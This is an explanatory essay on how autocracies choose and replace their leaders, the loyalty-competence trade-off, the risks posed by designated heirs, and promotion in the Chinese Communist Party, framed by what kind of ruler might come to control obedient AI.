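# How autocracies select their leaders, and who would end up controlling aligned AI

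## How do autocracies choose and replace their leaders?

An autocracy is a state whose top leader does not win office in free and fair competitive elections. Instead, a ruling party may promote someone through its ranks, an incumbent may pick his successor, a son may inherit from his father, or rivals may fight until one of them wins. Political scientists have studied these routes to office mostly to learn why some dictatorships outlive their dictators while others collapse. They have focused less on the kind of person each route brings to power.

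That question matters more if an autocrat comes to control aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its controller intends, whatever the controller's values. A ruler today needs soldiers, police and officials, who can stall, refuse or plot. Machines that did the same work without objection would remove much of that resistance, so what happens to everyone else would depend far more on the ruler's character. A benign ruler gives other people's welfare some positive weight, while a malign ruler, such as someone with strong psychopathic or sadistic traits, gives it no weight or negative weight. Which kind of ruler is each route to office more likely to produce?

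### Kinds of autocracy

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz, provides a widely used classification of 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. It defines a regime as the basic formal and informal rules for choosing leaders and policies, above all the unwritten rule about which group leaders can come from. Iran has been an autocracy since 1925, but by this definition it has had two regimes: a monarchy under a shah and then his son, and since 1979 a theocracy under clerics.

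The study classifies each regime by who controls policy, the choice of leader and the security apparatus. A ruling party controls these in a party regime, the officer corps in a military regime, a royal family in a monarchy, and a narrower group around one man in a personalist regime. Some cases are hybrids, and a few fit none of these types, such as South Africa before 1994, where elections were competitive but most of the population could not vote. The share of personalist regimes rose steadily over the period studied, until they rivalled party regimes as the most common type.

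Under personalist rule, the leader personally controls appointments, the security forces and policy, and no party, army or family council can check him. This is a matter of degree, which categories capture badly. The same three researchers later built an index that scores how personalist each leader's rule is, year by year. Four of its eight indicators concern parties and civilian posts: whether access to high office depends on loyalty to the leader, whether he created a new party to support himself, whether he picks the members of the party's executive committee, and whether that committee merely approves his decisions. The other four concern the military and security forces: whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus, whether he has set up his own paramilitary force, whether he promotes officers for loyalty, and whether he imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial.

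A country can therefore be a party regime and a personalist one at once, and the leader's power over his colleagues can change while the regime stays the same. The Communist Party controlled access to office in the Soviet Union for nearly all of its history, and formally it chose the leader. But Milan Svolik notes in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that historians distinguish Stalin before the purges of the 1930s from Stalin after them, when he could decide the fate of every Soviet official. (In a purge, the leader has members of the ruling elite dismissed, imprisoned or killed.) After Stalin died, the party elite regained some of its power over the leader. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) recounts how the party's Presidium forced out Georgy Malenkov in 1955, after about two years, and how insiders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

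Succession is institutionalized when it follows rules or settled practice that bind the incumbent, and a body he does not fully control carries it out. A country's written institutions are a poor guide to whether it has this kind of succession. Anne Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* compares Tanzania with Guinea. After independence, both became single-party states with legislatures that met and regular presidential elections. Tanzania also limited presidents to two terms and made the vice president the successor if the president died. Its presidents kept working cabinets whose senior members held real posts for long periods. The founding president, Julius Nyerere, retired after the 1985 elections, and the country has had four peaceful handovers since independence. Guinea's founding president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, had no term limit and no clear rule of succession, and he left the post of prime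 minister or defence minister empty for much of his rule. When he died in 1984, the army seized power before anyone had settled the succession. It disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution.

Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which ruled until 2000, only partly fits the definition. The rules limited each president to one six-year term, but he chose his own successor from his cabinet. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, counts eleven peaceful handovers by this method between 1934 and 2000. The president kept up the appearance that three or four ministers were in the running, and told the party his choice too late for the losers to act.

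### Routes to the top and what they reward

As Mexico shows, a regime's type does not determine how it chooses its leaders. A party regime may select them by committee or let the incumbent name his successor. In a military regime, power may pass from one general to the next by agreement or by coup.

Promotion through a ruling party takes decades, and at every step people higher up decide who advances. China after Deng Xiaoping is the usual example because its top bodies began to meet regularly and follow formal rules, though it has since lost the norms that limited a leader's time in office. Choice by the incumbent is quicker and more personal, as when Boris Yeltsin handed Russia to Vladimir Putin in 1999. *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond* (Goldring and Ward, 2025) argues from evidence on North Korea's two successions that personalist rulers help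 the heir build a following outside their own inner circle. Once in office, the heir uses these supporters to push aside his predecessor's men, and later turns on some of the supporters too.

Inheritance can put someone in office who has never been tested in a political contest. Bashar al-Asad was training as an eye doctor in London when his elder brother, the intended heir to their father, Syria's president, died in a car crash in 1994. Their father called Bashar home, sent him to a military academy and spent his own last years removing potential challengers. Leaders can also take power by winning a struggle, whether a coup, a civil war or a fight among lieutenants after a leader's death. Mobutu Sese Seko in Congo and Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic both took power in coups, and each ruled for about three decades.

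Real successions mix these methods. For two centuries the Ottoman Empire combined inheritance with struggle. Only a sultan's sons could succeed him, but when he died they raced to the capital, and the son who won over the court and the army became sultan and had his brothers killed.

A filter is any stage on the way to power that makes some kinds of people more likely to advance than others. The main qualities that a filter in an autocracy may favour are competence, loyalty and ruthlessness. Competence is the ability to get things done, whether that means running a province well or just counting votes in a committee. Loyalty is attachment to whoever decides promotions. Ruthlessness is willingness to harm people who stand in the way. A patron who fears for his position will look for loyalty, while a party that needs growth and tax revenue has reason to want competence. A fight in which losers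 go to prison favours people ruthless enough to strike early.

None of these traits is benevolence, because the people who choose the leader have little reason to select for it. A patron considers what a deputy will do for him, and committee members worry about their own posts. In a coup, the man with the troops wins, whatever his merits. The general population, whose welfare a benign ruler would care about, has no say at any of these stages, so a candidate gains little by caring about it, though he may gain something by seeming to. Competence serves kind and cruel purposes equally well, and how much good a loyal deputy does depends on whom he is loyal to. Ruthlessness is closest to the opposite of benevolence, but some ruthless people do terrible things for the sake of a public good they sincerely believe in.

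When an inner circle has a real choice of leader, its members have a selfish reason to avoid a man who enjoys cruelty, since he could easily hurt them. This probably does little to protect anyone else. A ruler can treat his colleagues well while letting a province starve, and an ambitious man who enjoys cruelty has good reason to hide it until he has won power.

### Selection and constraint

The person who reaches the post explains only part of what a ruler does. Call that part the selection effect. The constraint effect is the part that comes from what other people can stop, punish or threaten. Mao Zedong makes the difference visible. Svolik notes that historians of China distinguish Mao before 1958, who listened to interests within the system, from the later Mao, who simply overrode them. China had not chosen a new leader in between, so selection cannot explain the change; most of it presumably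 came from the weakening of the people around him. Had a different man held the same unchecked power in 1958 and used it more gently, the gap between the two would have been a selection effect. (Long rule may also alter a man's character, which neither term covers well.)

Svolik argues that a dictator can gradually escape the constraints his allies place on him. No court can enforce a bargain between them, so only the allies' threat to remove him deters him from taking more than his share. Rebellion is dangerous and its outcome uncertain, so when he takes a little more power than they agreed, the allies may let it pass. Each time he gets away with it, he becomes harder to remove. Most dictators never complete this process, because their allies rebel or the threat of rebellion deters them. The few who do become what Svolik calls established autocrats, whom their own circle can no longer credibly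 threaten.

A party leader with strong colleagues may behave decently because he has to, in which case his record is weak evidence of what he would do if he no longer needed them.

### How often leaders leave, and by what door

Meng reports that 44 per cent of leadership transitions in autocracies between 1946 and 2008 were not peaceful, meaning that either the old leader's exit or the new one's entry broke with regular procedure. Svolik studied autocrats who lost office in those years by non-constitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Of the 303 whose manner of exit he could establish, regime insiders removed 205, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings brought down 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik counts any forced removal by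 insiders as a coup, including Khrushchev's fall, in which no troops took over the state.

Natural death in office is much less common. In *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority), Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor found 79 cases from 1946 to 2012. Svolik's full list has 316 non-constitutional exits over a slightly shorter period, or about four for each natural death in office.

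An autocrat's risk of being ousted differs greatly by type of regime. Geddes and colleagues calculated the chance that a leader loses office in a given year, excluding natural death and foreign invasion. It is between 16 and 20 per cent for military rulers, depending on the dataset, and about 5 per cent for monarchs. Party leaders fall somewhat more often than monarchs. Regimes tend to outlast their leaders. The average leader lasts about seven years before an ouster, and the average regime about twice as long. Personalist regimes are the exception, because they tend to fall when their ruler does. Some 45 per cent of leadership changes also ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter of ousters led to democracy.

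Rulers who have lasted, by contrast, are more likely to die in office or fall to a revolt than to be removed by a coup. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined the 181 leaders who governed autocracies other than monarchies at some point between 1992 and 2019. Of those with twenty years or more in power, 31 per cent died in office, revolts removed 24 per cent, and coups removed 10 per cent. Among the personalists in that group, 40 per cent died in office, protests ousted 20 per cent, and civil wars ousted 13 per cent. Few leaders last twenty years, so a handful of cases would change these percentages. Still, the pattern fits Svolik's argument that once a ruler has broken the power of his inner circle, it rarely removes him, and his rule ends through illness, mass protest or an army from outside.

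The men who surround such a ruler on his deathbed have therefore chosen to put up with him, and they usually manage the handover among themselves. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor found that the regime was still in place a year after 87 per cent of deaths in office, compared with 43 per cent of other kinds of exit. Coups occurred in the year of the death in only 6 per cent of cases. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the chairman of the Senate should have stood in for him under the constitution, but power passed smoothly to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev. A leader's death is more dangerous to a regime whose institutions he has gutted. When the leader died, 22 per cent of highly personalized regimes collapsed, compared with 6 per cent of those with a strong party or other working institutions.

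Rulers stay in office partly because they fear what will happen to them if they lose it. In Geddes and colleagues' data, 69 per cent of personalist leaders went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed after being ousted, compared with 37 per cent of party leaders. A party that outlasts its leader's rule can protect him, but a personalist ruler has usually destroyed any organisation that could guarantee his safety. Even when democracy followed, only 36 per cent of ousted personalist leaders avoided exile, prison and being killed.

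### Do succession rules make a difference?

Autocracies usually have no formal successor in place. *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession* (Lee 2026), an undergraduate thesis that draws on several international datasets, finds that autocracies had a formal successor about 21 per cent of the time from 1966 to 2023, and hereditary arrangements only about 3 per cent of the time. Father-to-son handovers are rare outside monarchies. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee 2007), which uses data on 258 rulers, finds that when the incumbent had risen through a party, the next leader usually came from that party too.

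Rulers have a good reason not to name a successor. Doing so reassures the elite about the future, but it also creates a rival with followers, resources and a reason to hurry the ruler's exit. The political scientist John Herz described this in 1952 as the crown prince problem. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan thought he had avoided it. In 2019, after 29 years as president, he gave the office to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev but kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. When protests over fuel prices spread in January 2022, Tokayev took over the chairmanship and arrested Nazarbayev's intelligence chief. People passed over for the succession are also dangerous to the ruler. Robert Mugabe's apparent plan to install his wife, Grace, as his successor led Zimbabwe's army to remove him in 2017, after 37 years in power.

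Scholars have long treated a ruling party as the main solution to this problem. They argue that ambitious people will wait their turn if the party can promise them one. Meng doubts this because autocrats had a ruling party 87 per cent of the time between 1946 and 2008, so merely having one cannot explain why some regimes hand over power peacefully and others do not. Leaders created many of these parties themselves, and in separate work on party strength, Meng found that most ruling parties do not survive the departure of their first leader.

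Meng argues that a rule giving power to a particular person does make peaceful succession more likely. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) uses original data on African constitutions and finds that autocracies which formally name the vice president as successor are more likely to have peaceful transitions. In her account, a good rule must lower the threat of a coup against the incumbent, so that he can leave safely, and make the successor strong enough to take over. A vice president has an office, money and people who owe him favours, which discourages other factions from contesting the handover. Naming someone with no power base of his own does little. An earlier version of the research, *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes* (Meng 2017), compares rules with parties directly. In worldwide data from 1946 to 2015, having a ruling party was not a strong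 predictor of peaceful succession. In 47 African countries, written rules and a clear successor were associated with repeated handovers whether or not the regime had a long-standing party.

*Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein, 2017) similarly finds that autocrats with institutionalized succession rules face fewer coup attempts. A coup needs accomplices, and people who can expect promotion under the rules have more to gain by waiting than by joining in. Any of them might also inform on the plotters. The result held when Frantz and Stein used instrumental variables, a statistical technique meant to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of whatever led rulers to adopt them.

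Sharman doubts that this separation has succeeded. If secure rulers are the ones who can safely name a successor, succession rules and stability will go together even if the rules have no effect. To test this, he trained a machine-learning model to estimate coup risk in 2,400 country-years across 103 countries, then checked whether that risk predicted having a vice president. As he expected, countries at higher risk were less likely to have one. Meng's theory implies the opposite, that endangered rulers should be the keenest to adopt a succession rule. Sharman's result suggests that some of the stability Meng and Frantz and Stein observed probably preceded the rules, though adopting a rule may still make a secure ruler more secure.

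The dispute matters less for what the next ruler is like than who chooses the vice president, and in many of these regimes the president does. A constitution can then make the handover peaceful while still letting the incumbent choose the successor. Sharman describes the post as patronage, which presidents have given to leaders of other ethnic groups, factions and even parties in return for support. A president worried about his own safety would rather have a deputy too weak to replace him early, but Meng found that kind of successor least able to secure a peaceful handover.

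## Why do autocrats prefer loyal subordinates to able ones?

A president who wants a deputy too weak to replace him has a similar worry about everyone he appoints. He needs capable people to run the army, the treasury and the police, but capable people are also better placed to betray him. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. It affects succession because the next ruler is often one of the last ruler's subordinates. A ruler who spends twenty years appointing people who could not threaten him narrows the field of possible heirs, whether or not he names one.

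### Why an able adviser is cheaper to bribe

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) that autocrats can face a trade-off between loyalty and ability even if able people are no more ambitious and no less grateful than others. In their model, an able adviser wants the same things as a mediocre one, but he is more dangerous because he can better judge whether a plot will succeed.

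The model has a dictator, an adviser (the vizier of the title) and an enemy who wants the dictator's job. The enemy may be strong or weak, and the dictator cannot tell which. He could protect himself with an expensive measure, such as a crackdown, but that would waste money if the enemy is weak. He therefore relies on the adviser to tell him when to act, but the enemy can reward the adviser for keeping quiet.

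Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, use a simpler version of this model that is easy to work through with numbers. The adviser always notices a strong enemy, but the less competent he is, the more often he mistakes a weak enemy for a strong one. When he sees no danger, there is none, and he has nothing to gain from lying. When he does see danger, he can warn the dictator and be sure of his wage, or gamble by saying that all is well. If the enemy is strong, the dictator falls and the adviser collects his reward. If the enemy is weak, the dictator survives, discovers the lie and punishes him.

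The adviser stays loyal as long as the enemy's reward is less than

w + (1 − θ) × ((1 − q) / q) × (w + π)

Here w is his wage, θ is his competence on a scale from 0 to 1, q is the chance that the enemy is strong, and π is the penalty for treason. Suppose the wage is 1, the enemy is as likely to be strong as weak, and a traitor who fails gets nothing. An adviser with no competence sees danger every time, so he learns nothing from seeing it and still gives the plot an even chance. He will give up his certain wage only for a reward of more than 2. At half competence, two-thirds of his alarms are real, and the reward only has to exceed 1.5. A fully competent adviser who sees danger knows that the plot will succeed, so any reward above his wage is enough.

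| Adviser's competence | How often he sees danger | Chance that the danger is real | Reward that turns him, with no penalty | Reward that turns him, with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| Half | 3/4 of the time | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Full | 1/2 of the time | Certain | 1 | 1 |

As the last column shows, punishment does not deter the most competent adviser, because he betrays the dictator only when he knows the dictator will fall and be unable to punish him. A higher wage would make him more expensive to bribe, but the dictator has to pay it whether or not anyone is plotting. The enemy pays the bribe only if he wins, and he can then use the whole country's resources to pay it. The trade-off between loyalty and ability would disappear if the adviser could not be bribed, as with an aligned AI.

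### When can a ruler afford able people?

The dictator weighs the money a competent adviser saves him on needless precautions against the greater risk that the adviser will betray him. Egorov and Sonin show that he chooses a less competent adviser when his enemies are more likely to be strong and when he has more to lose by falling from power. He chooses a more competent one when precautions are expensive, because false alarms then cost him more.

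Sonin applied the theory to Russia in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a column in The Moscow Times. Several Russian ministers had publicly criticised a law passed in retaliation for American sanctions, while members of parliament kept quiet. Sonin argued that this was because ministers have real responsibilities, so the president cannot choose them for loyalty alone. He also cited Hitler's replacement of professional commanders with old Nazi Party comrades in the last months of the war. These examples illustrate the theory, but Sonin picked them because they fit it.

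How much a ruler loses by being ousted depends partly on what happens to him afterwards. If he expects his successor to leave him alone in retirement, he can tolerate a somewhat higher risk of losing office, and so he can employ abler people. Ousted personalist leaders tend to fare worse than ousted party leaders, so the theory implies that personalist leaders would choose less competent subordinates than equally talented party leaders would.

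A ruler can also make losing power more dangerous for himself by repressing his rivals. In the 2023 model, whoever wins a struggle for power decides whether to repress the loser. Repression may bring him a period without a challenger, but it also gives him a reputation for it. Anyone who later overthrows him will fear what he would do if he returned to power, and so has good reason to repress him. A ruler who has repressed a rival therefore has more to lose if he is overthrown, so he chooses advisers who are harder to bribe. Egorov and Sonin find that subordinates are at least as competent where no one represses as where everyone does, and that among repressive regimes, subordinates are less competent where repression is more effective.

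Losing power has not always been so dangerous. Egorov and Sonin point out that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held office more than once, and that General Santa Anna came back at least five times. In their theory, rulers who can expect to survive defeat should have abler subordinates. They also expect the quality of a dictator's circle to decline as he grows more afraid of losing power, though they mention Francisco Franco as an exception. In 1957, almost two decades into his rule, he brought in the technocrats who reformed Spain's economy.

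Egorov and Sonin wrote the 2023 paper to explain disastrous decisions such as the invasion of Ukraine. They argue that a repressive ruler gets worse advice and so becomes more likely to make a fatal mistake, but their model supports only part of this argument. In the model, a less competent adviser makes the ruler safer from overthrow, because the adviser is harder to bribe and never overlooks a strong enemy. He errs only by raising false alarms, which lead the ruler to waste resources fighting threats that do not exist. Such an error could describe a needless war, but it does not explain a decision that brings the ruler down.

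The trade-off can also arise when the adviser has no secret to sell. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who does a job, such as running the economy, and decides how loyal to be. His loyalty affects the dictator's chances of survival. If the dictator falls, the next one may hire an able economist, who therefore has less reason to take risks for the current ruler. Someone whose only qualification is the dictator's favour has much more to fear from a change of ruler.

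Zakharov finds that dictators who care about economic performance hire more competent people and lose power sooner. Dictators who have been in office for a long time are therefore less likely to care about it. Suppose half of all new dictators care about economic performance, and they tend to fall earlier than the rest. After ten years, most of the dictators still in power will be ones who do not care. Those who do care are not necessarily kinder, since a ruler may want a strong economy only to pay for a larger army. But a ruler who wants to make his people better off also needs competent officials, and he would run the same risk by hiring them.

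The evidence for these models is less developed than the theory. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, studied how long cabinet ministers in postcolonial sub-Saharan Africa kept their posts. A minister's risk of dismissal rose at first, then dropped once he was well established. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi argue that leaders' fears for their own survival explain much of the lack of competence in African governments. The pattern fits a leader who removes ministers as they become dangerous and keeps those who have become too strong to remove, but it would also appear if leaders needed a few years to find out which ministers were competent. Egorov and Sonin cite four studies that found the trade-off between loyalty and competence in practice, but all four are about China.

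In a newer model, the danger is that the subordinate himself may try to take the ruler's place. Gehlbach describes the model, which he developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*. They find that rulers generally want a right-hand man who is neither too incompetent nor too competent. Gehlbach's example is Vyacheslav Molotov, who was able enough to be useful to Stalin but not as able as Trotsky. A ruler who is incompetent himself may do best with no deputy at all. Idi Amin of Uganda, for example, often served as his own defence minister. A very able ruler can risk an able deputy. Kemal Atatürk relied for most of his presidency on İsmet İnönü, who succeeded him as president of Turkey.

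If this is right, a ruler's own ability affects the quality of his possible successors. Atatürk left behind a man who could run the country, while Amin had no regular deputy who could have taken over.

### The heir as a dangerous subordinate

The crown prince problem makes an heir more dangerous than other subordinates, and he can weaken the ruler even without plotting against him. Ivan Marovic (2022), writing for the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, points out that a dictator's power depends partly on his role as arbiter between factions. Once there is an heir, a faction that loses an argument can appeal to him and hope he will reverse the decision later.

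Refusing to name a successor is also dangerous. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) explain in *Delivering Stability* that the elite stay loyal because they expect rewards, and an ageing ruler with no heir cannot promise that the rewards will continue after his death. His supporters start preparing for the fight to succeed him, and some may strike while he is still alive. In Konrad and Mui's (2017) model in *The Prince—or Better No Prince?*, a named successor is a greater threat to the ruler than anyone else, but can also protect him from other challengers.

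In *Autocracy* (1987), the economist Gordon Tullock proposed that a ruler choose a much younger successor, preferably a son, who has time to wait. A brother or general of the ruler's own age may have only a few years left to enjoy power.

*Last step to the throne* (Zhou 2021) models how the relationship between a ruler and his heir changes over time. In each period the ruler may die, and the risk grows as he ages. If the ruler survives, the heir decides how hard to work to build his own power and then whether to challenge the ruler. His chance of winning equals his share of power. If he does not rebel, the ruler decides whether to dismiss him. The ruler's only reason to keep him is that he cares somewhat about what happens to the regime after his death, and a more powerful heir is more likely to hold on to the throne once he inherits it.

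A ruler and his heir get along at first, because the heir is too weak to be a threat, and again at the end, because a dying ruler gains little by dismissing the only man who can carry on his regime. The dangerous time is in between, when the heir has become powerful and the ruler is still healthy. A sensible heir keeps a low profile during these years and stops trying to gather supporters. But if the ruler lives too long, a low profile may not save the heir, since some of the elite will gather around him whether or not he encourages them.

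In Zhou's model, fear as well as greed can start a fight between ruler and heir. The model assumes that a dismissed heir ends up as badly off as a failed rebel, so an heir who is sure that the ruler is about to dismiss him loses nothing by rebelling, however poor his chances. The ruler knows this, which gives him another reason to act early. Chinese history supports this harsh assumption. Zhou identified 27 crown princes who lost their titles after 221 BC, and the emperor who dismissed them or his successor executed 21 of them.

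Zhou's Chinese figures also suggest that a secure position makes an heir less dangerous. A son of the empress had a stronger claim than his half-brothers, and only 4 of 46 such crown princes (about 9 per cent) came into conflict with the emperor, compared with about 20 per cent of other crown princes. Conflict was also more common when a crown prince had more brothers, and so more possible replacements. Of those with up to five brothers, 13 per cent clashed with the emperor, compared with 30 per cent of those with more than ten. These are simple comparisons of fairly small groups, and emperors with many sons may have differed in other ways, such as by ruling longer.

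A fixed order of succession can backfire if it gives the ruler an heir who is already powerful. Saudi Arabia passed the throne among the sons of its founder, who were often close in age and had spent decades building their own followings. King Abdullah tried to settle the next two successions by naming a deputy crown prince, Muqrin. But his plan did not bind Salman, who became king in 2015. Salman removed Muqrin, promoted his nephew Mohammed bin Nayef, and two years later replaced the nephew with his own 31-year-old son, Mohammed bin Salman.

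### Do rulers choose weak heirs?

A ruler who wants to live long should prefer an heir who cannot hurt him. Kennedy (2008), cited in Li, Yu and Zhang's *Successor's Dillemma* (2015), argues that authoritarian elites have an incentive to appoint weak successors because a strong, independent leader could cut them off from government resources. Li and colleagues theorize that a ruler names a successor only when he can remove him, and that heirs who behave aggressively are less likely to reach office. They report that data on 169 long-serving dictators between 1875 and 2011 support both predictions.

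Zhou's model only partly supports the claim. When a ruler can choose freely between two candidates, he picks the weaker one only if the two are close in power, because an heir who is too weak will lose the throne as soon as he inherits it. A ruler who wants a powerful heir can reduce the danger he poses by waiting until late in his own life to name him. This reasoning depends on the ruler caring what happens after his death, since otherwise he would have no reason in this model to name an heir.

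A ruler therefore wants someone who is weak compared with him now but will be strong enough to hold off everyone else later. He can judge a candidate's current strength fairly well, because he can see who commands troops and who has friends in the provinces. It is harder to predict how a man will behave once he has troops of his own. The candidate also has good reason to hide any ambition, as Zhou's cautious heir does. A ruler who tries to choose someone harmless may therefore end up with an ambitious man who has enough self-control to seem harmless.

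Egypt and Cameroon each had a successor of this second kind. Gamal Abdel Nasser made Anwar Sadat his vice president in 1969, though it is unclear whether Nasser wanted him as a lasting heir. When Nasser died the next year, the men who ran the interior ministry, the intelligence service and the ruling party accepted Sadat as president, largely because they expected to control him. Sadat had them arrested in May 1971. He later expelled Egypt's Soviet military advisers, went to war with Israel and then made peace with it.

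In 1982 Cameroon's president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, resigned in favor of his prime minister, Paul Biya, a career official with no real following of his own. Ahidjo stayed on as chairman of the ruling party and seems to have expected to keep control through it. Within a year Biya had taken over the party as well. In 1984 a court sentenced Ahidjo, who had left the country, to death, and Biya went on to rule for more than four decades. Nazarbayev made much the same mistake in Kazakhstan when he handed the presidency to Tokayev.

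Sadat and Biya had few supporters when they were deputies, but the presidency gave them control of appointments and the security forces, and they used it quickly. Their predecessors and rivals had assumed that they lacked ability or will because they lacked power.

Cases like these are also easier to remember than the heirs who really were weak. Mao's last choice of successor, Hua Guofeng, had spent most of his career in the provinces and had few allies at the top. He had Mao's widow and her faction arrested within a month of Mao's death in 1976, but Deng Xiaoping soon outmanoeuvred him, and by 1981 he had lost all his main posts. No one seems to have counted how many heirs turn out like Sadat or like Hua. Those who stay in power for long are probably mostly like Sadat, because incumbents favour heirs who seem harmless, and the struggle after the incumbent leaves removes many of those who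 really are.

### Where does kindness come in?

The people in these models care about wages, bribes, punishment, power and sometimes a legacy. None cares about the population or has any moral objection to what the ruler does.

Suppose some advisers in the model had a conscience. An adviser who hated what a cruel ruler was doing would be glad to see him fall, so the enemy could bribe him with a smaller reward. The same adviser would be harder to bribe under a kind ruler, because he would want the ruler to stay. A cruel ruler would therefore have good reason to keep people with a conscience out of his inner circle, and a kind one would have reason to bring them in. If the next ruler came from that circle, he would tend to resemble the last one.

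Marginal Revolution's *Are autocratic successors less fierce?* (2005) raises the opposite possibility, that successors should be less fierce because tyrants fear fierce underlings. Both effects could operate at once, since a cruel ruler wants subordinates who are fierce towards the population but meek towards him. Someone who can be both is dangerous because, once he becomes ruler, he no longer has a superior to defer to.

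People can also hide their good intentions from a ruler. Franco named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, and the prince promised to preserve the regime. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped Spain become a democracy. Nikita Khrushchev carried out Stalin's purges in Moscow and Ukraine, but after Stalin's death he denounced them and freed many of the prisoners. Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him, and eventually did, which may partly explain his restraint. But Stalin had years to observe Khrushchev and evidently did not foresee what he would do.

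## Does promotion through a ruling party select for ability?

A dictator who chooses his own deputies has reason to pass over able people. A large ruling party might do better, since it can test people in thousands of lower posts before any of them gets near the top. The Chinese Communist Party is the main test case. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year between 1979 and 2019, and some scholars partly credit a system that promoted officials who delivered growth. Others have studied the same officials' careers and concluded that promotion depended instead on whom they had worked for.

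### How a Chinese official rises

The party has five tiers of leadership: township, county, city, province and centre. Each locality has a party secretary, who ranks first, and a head of government, such as a mayor or provincial governor, who ranks second. Officials often move from the second post to the first, in the same place or elsewhere. A party committee formally appoints the leaders one tier below it. The party's personnel office, the Organization Department, investigates the candidates. It also supervises or coordinates turnover at all five tiers, according to Cheng Li's *China's Midterm Jockeying*.

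Xi Jinping rose through nearly every level of the hierarchy. In 1982 he became deputy party secretary of a rural county in Hebei. He then spent 17 years in Fujian, where he ran a poor prefecture, the provincial capital and finally the provincial government. He led Zhejiang province from 2002 and Shanghai for a few months in 2007, joined the Politburo Standing Committee that autumn, and became general secretary in 2012. This is a normal career for a Chinese leader. Su and Tao (2024) note in *Meritocracy or Patronage?* that since the 1990s more than 80 per cent of Politburo members had held a post in at least one province before they rose higher.

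Su and Tao also describe how the party assesses its officials. The five headings on the standard annual form are virtue, ability, diligence, achievement and integrity. An official's peers and subordinates grade him on each, and the party committee above him decides his final rating. Some places score achievement in points. In 2017 Laiwu, a district in Shandong, scored its township leaders on 38 items worth 1,000 points in total. Construction projects and attracting investment were worth 100 points each, government revenue 80, and various party work 230. A serious failure in certain areas, such as workplace safety or pollution, disqualified an official whatever his score.

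A high rating does not earn an official a promotion. Over forty years, none of the party's promotion rules has required a high rating. A low rating can block a promotion, because at least two-thirds of a candidate's colleagues must grade him "excellent" or "competent", but very few officials fail. In Gansu province in 2021, only 1 per cent of 2,038 leading officials did. Organization Department officials have admitted that they largely disregard the ratings when choosing provincial leaders. Su and Tao conclude that the assessments exist mainly to keep officials doing their jobs.

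Fewer people decide promotions nearer the top. *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2019) explains that the Central Committee, with about 200 full members, formally elects the Politburo of about 25, but votes on a list with exactly as many names as seats. The process is secret, but most scholars believe the outgoing Politburo, especially its Standing Committee, draws up the list. The Politburo also controls the list for the Central Committee. Before the 2012 election, as many as 1,000 investigators toured the country to find suitable people, and the party congress then had 108 candidates for every 100 places.

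### Does growth earn promotion?

*Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) is the best-known evidence that the party promotes on merit. Li and Zhou followed the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs. Economists began to describe Chinese politics as a tournament with GDP as the score. But Su and Tao report that in 2010, Tao and other colleagues corrected errors in the data and the result disappeared.

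Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, studied who advanced within the Central Committee between 1982 and 2002 and found no evidence that strong economic growth brought a higher rank. According to Kostka and Yu's (2015) summary of the findings, factional ties to top leaders, education, and the revenue an official's province collected did help. Collecting revenue is also a kind of performance, but one that gives the leadership money to spend.

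*Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2014) partly supports both sides. In its data on provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009, economic growth improved the chances of promotion only for officials with ties to top politicians, and ties without growth did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that a leader can safely promote an able official if an old connection makes him loyal. This would soften the trade-off between loyalty and competence, but it would still shut out able people who had never worked with anyone important. The sample is small for such a subtle pattern. According to *Promotion through Connections* (2017), it covers 258 terms in office, of which 26 per cent ended in promotion. The analysis therefore has to divide about 67 promotions between connected and unconnected officials.

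Su and Tao assembled a longer record, covering every provincial party secretary and governor from 1978 to 2020. In an average year, about 10 per cent of them were promoted. Leaders whose provinces had grown faster than the rest of the country since they took office were no more likely to be promoted. The data are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about 1.5 percentage points in a leader's yearly chance of promotion when his province grew one standard deviation faster than average. Having once worked with the country's top leader raised that chance by 7.5 points.

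A clever or charming official might attract a patron and also win promotion without the patron's help. To account for this, Su and Tao compared each official with himself over time. For example, when Hu Jintao replaced Jiang Zemin, Jiang's former colleagues lost their tie to the top leader and Hu's gained one, but their intelligence and charm had not changed. Measured this way, the advantage rose to 17.5 points, with a wide margin of error (roughly 5 to 30 points). The method is less useful for testing merit because it removes whatever is constant about a person, including his ability.

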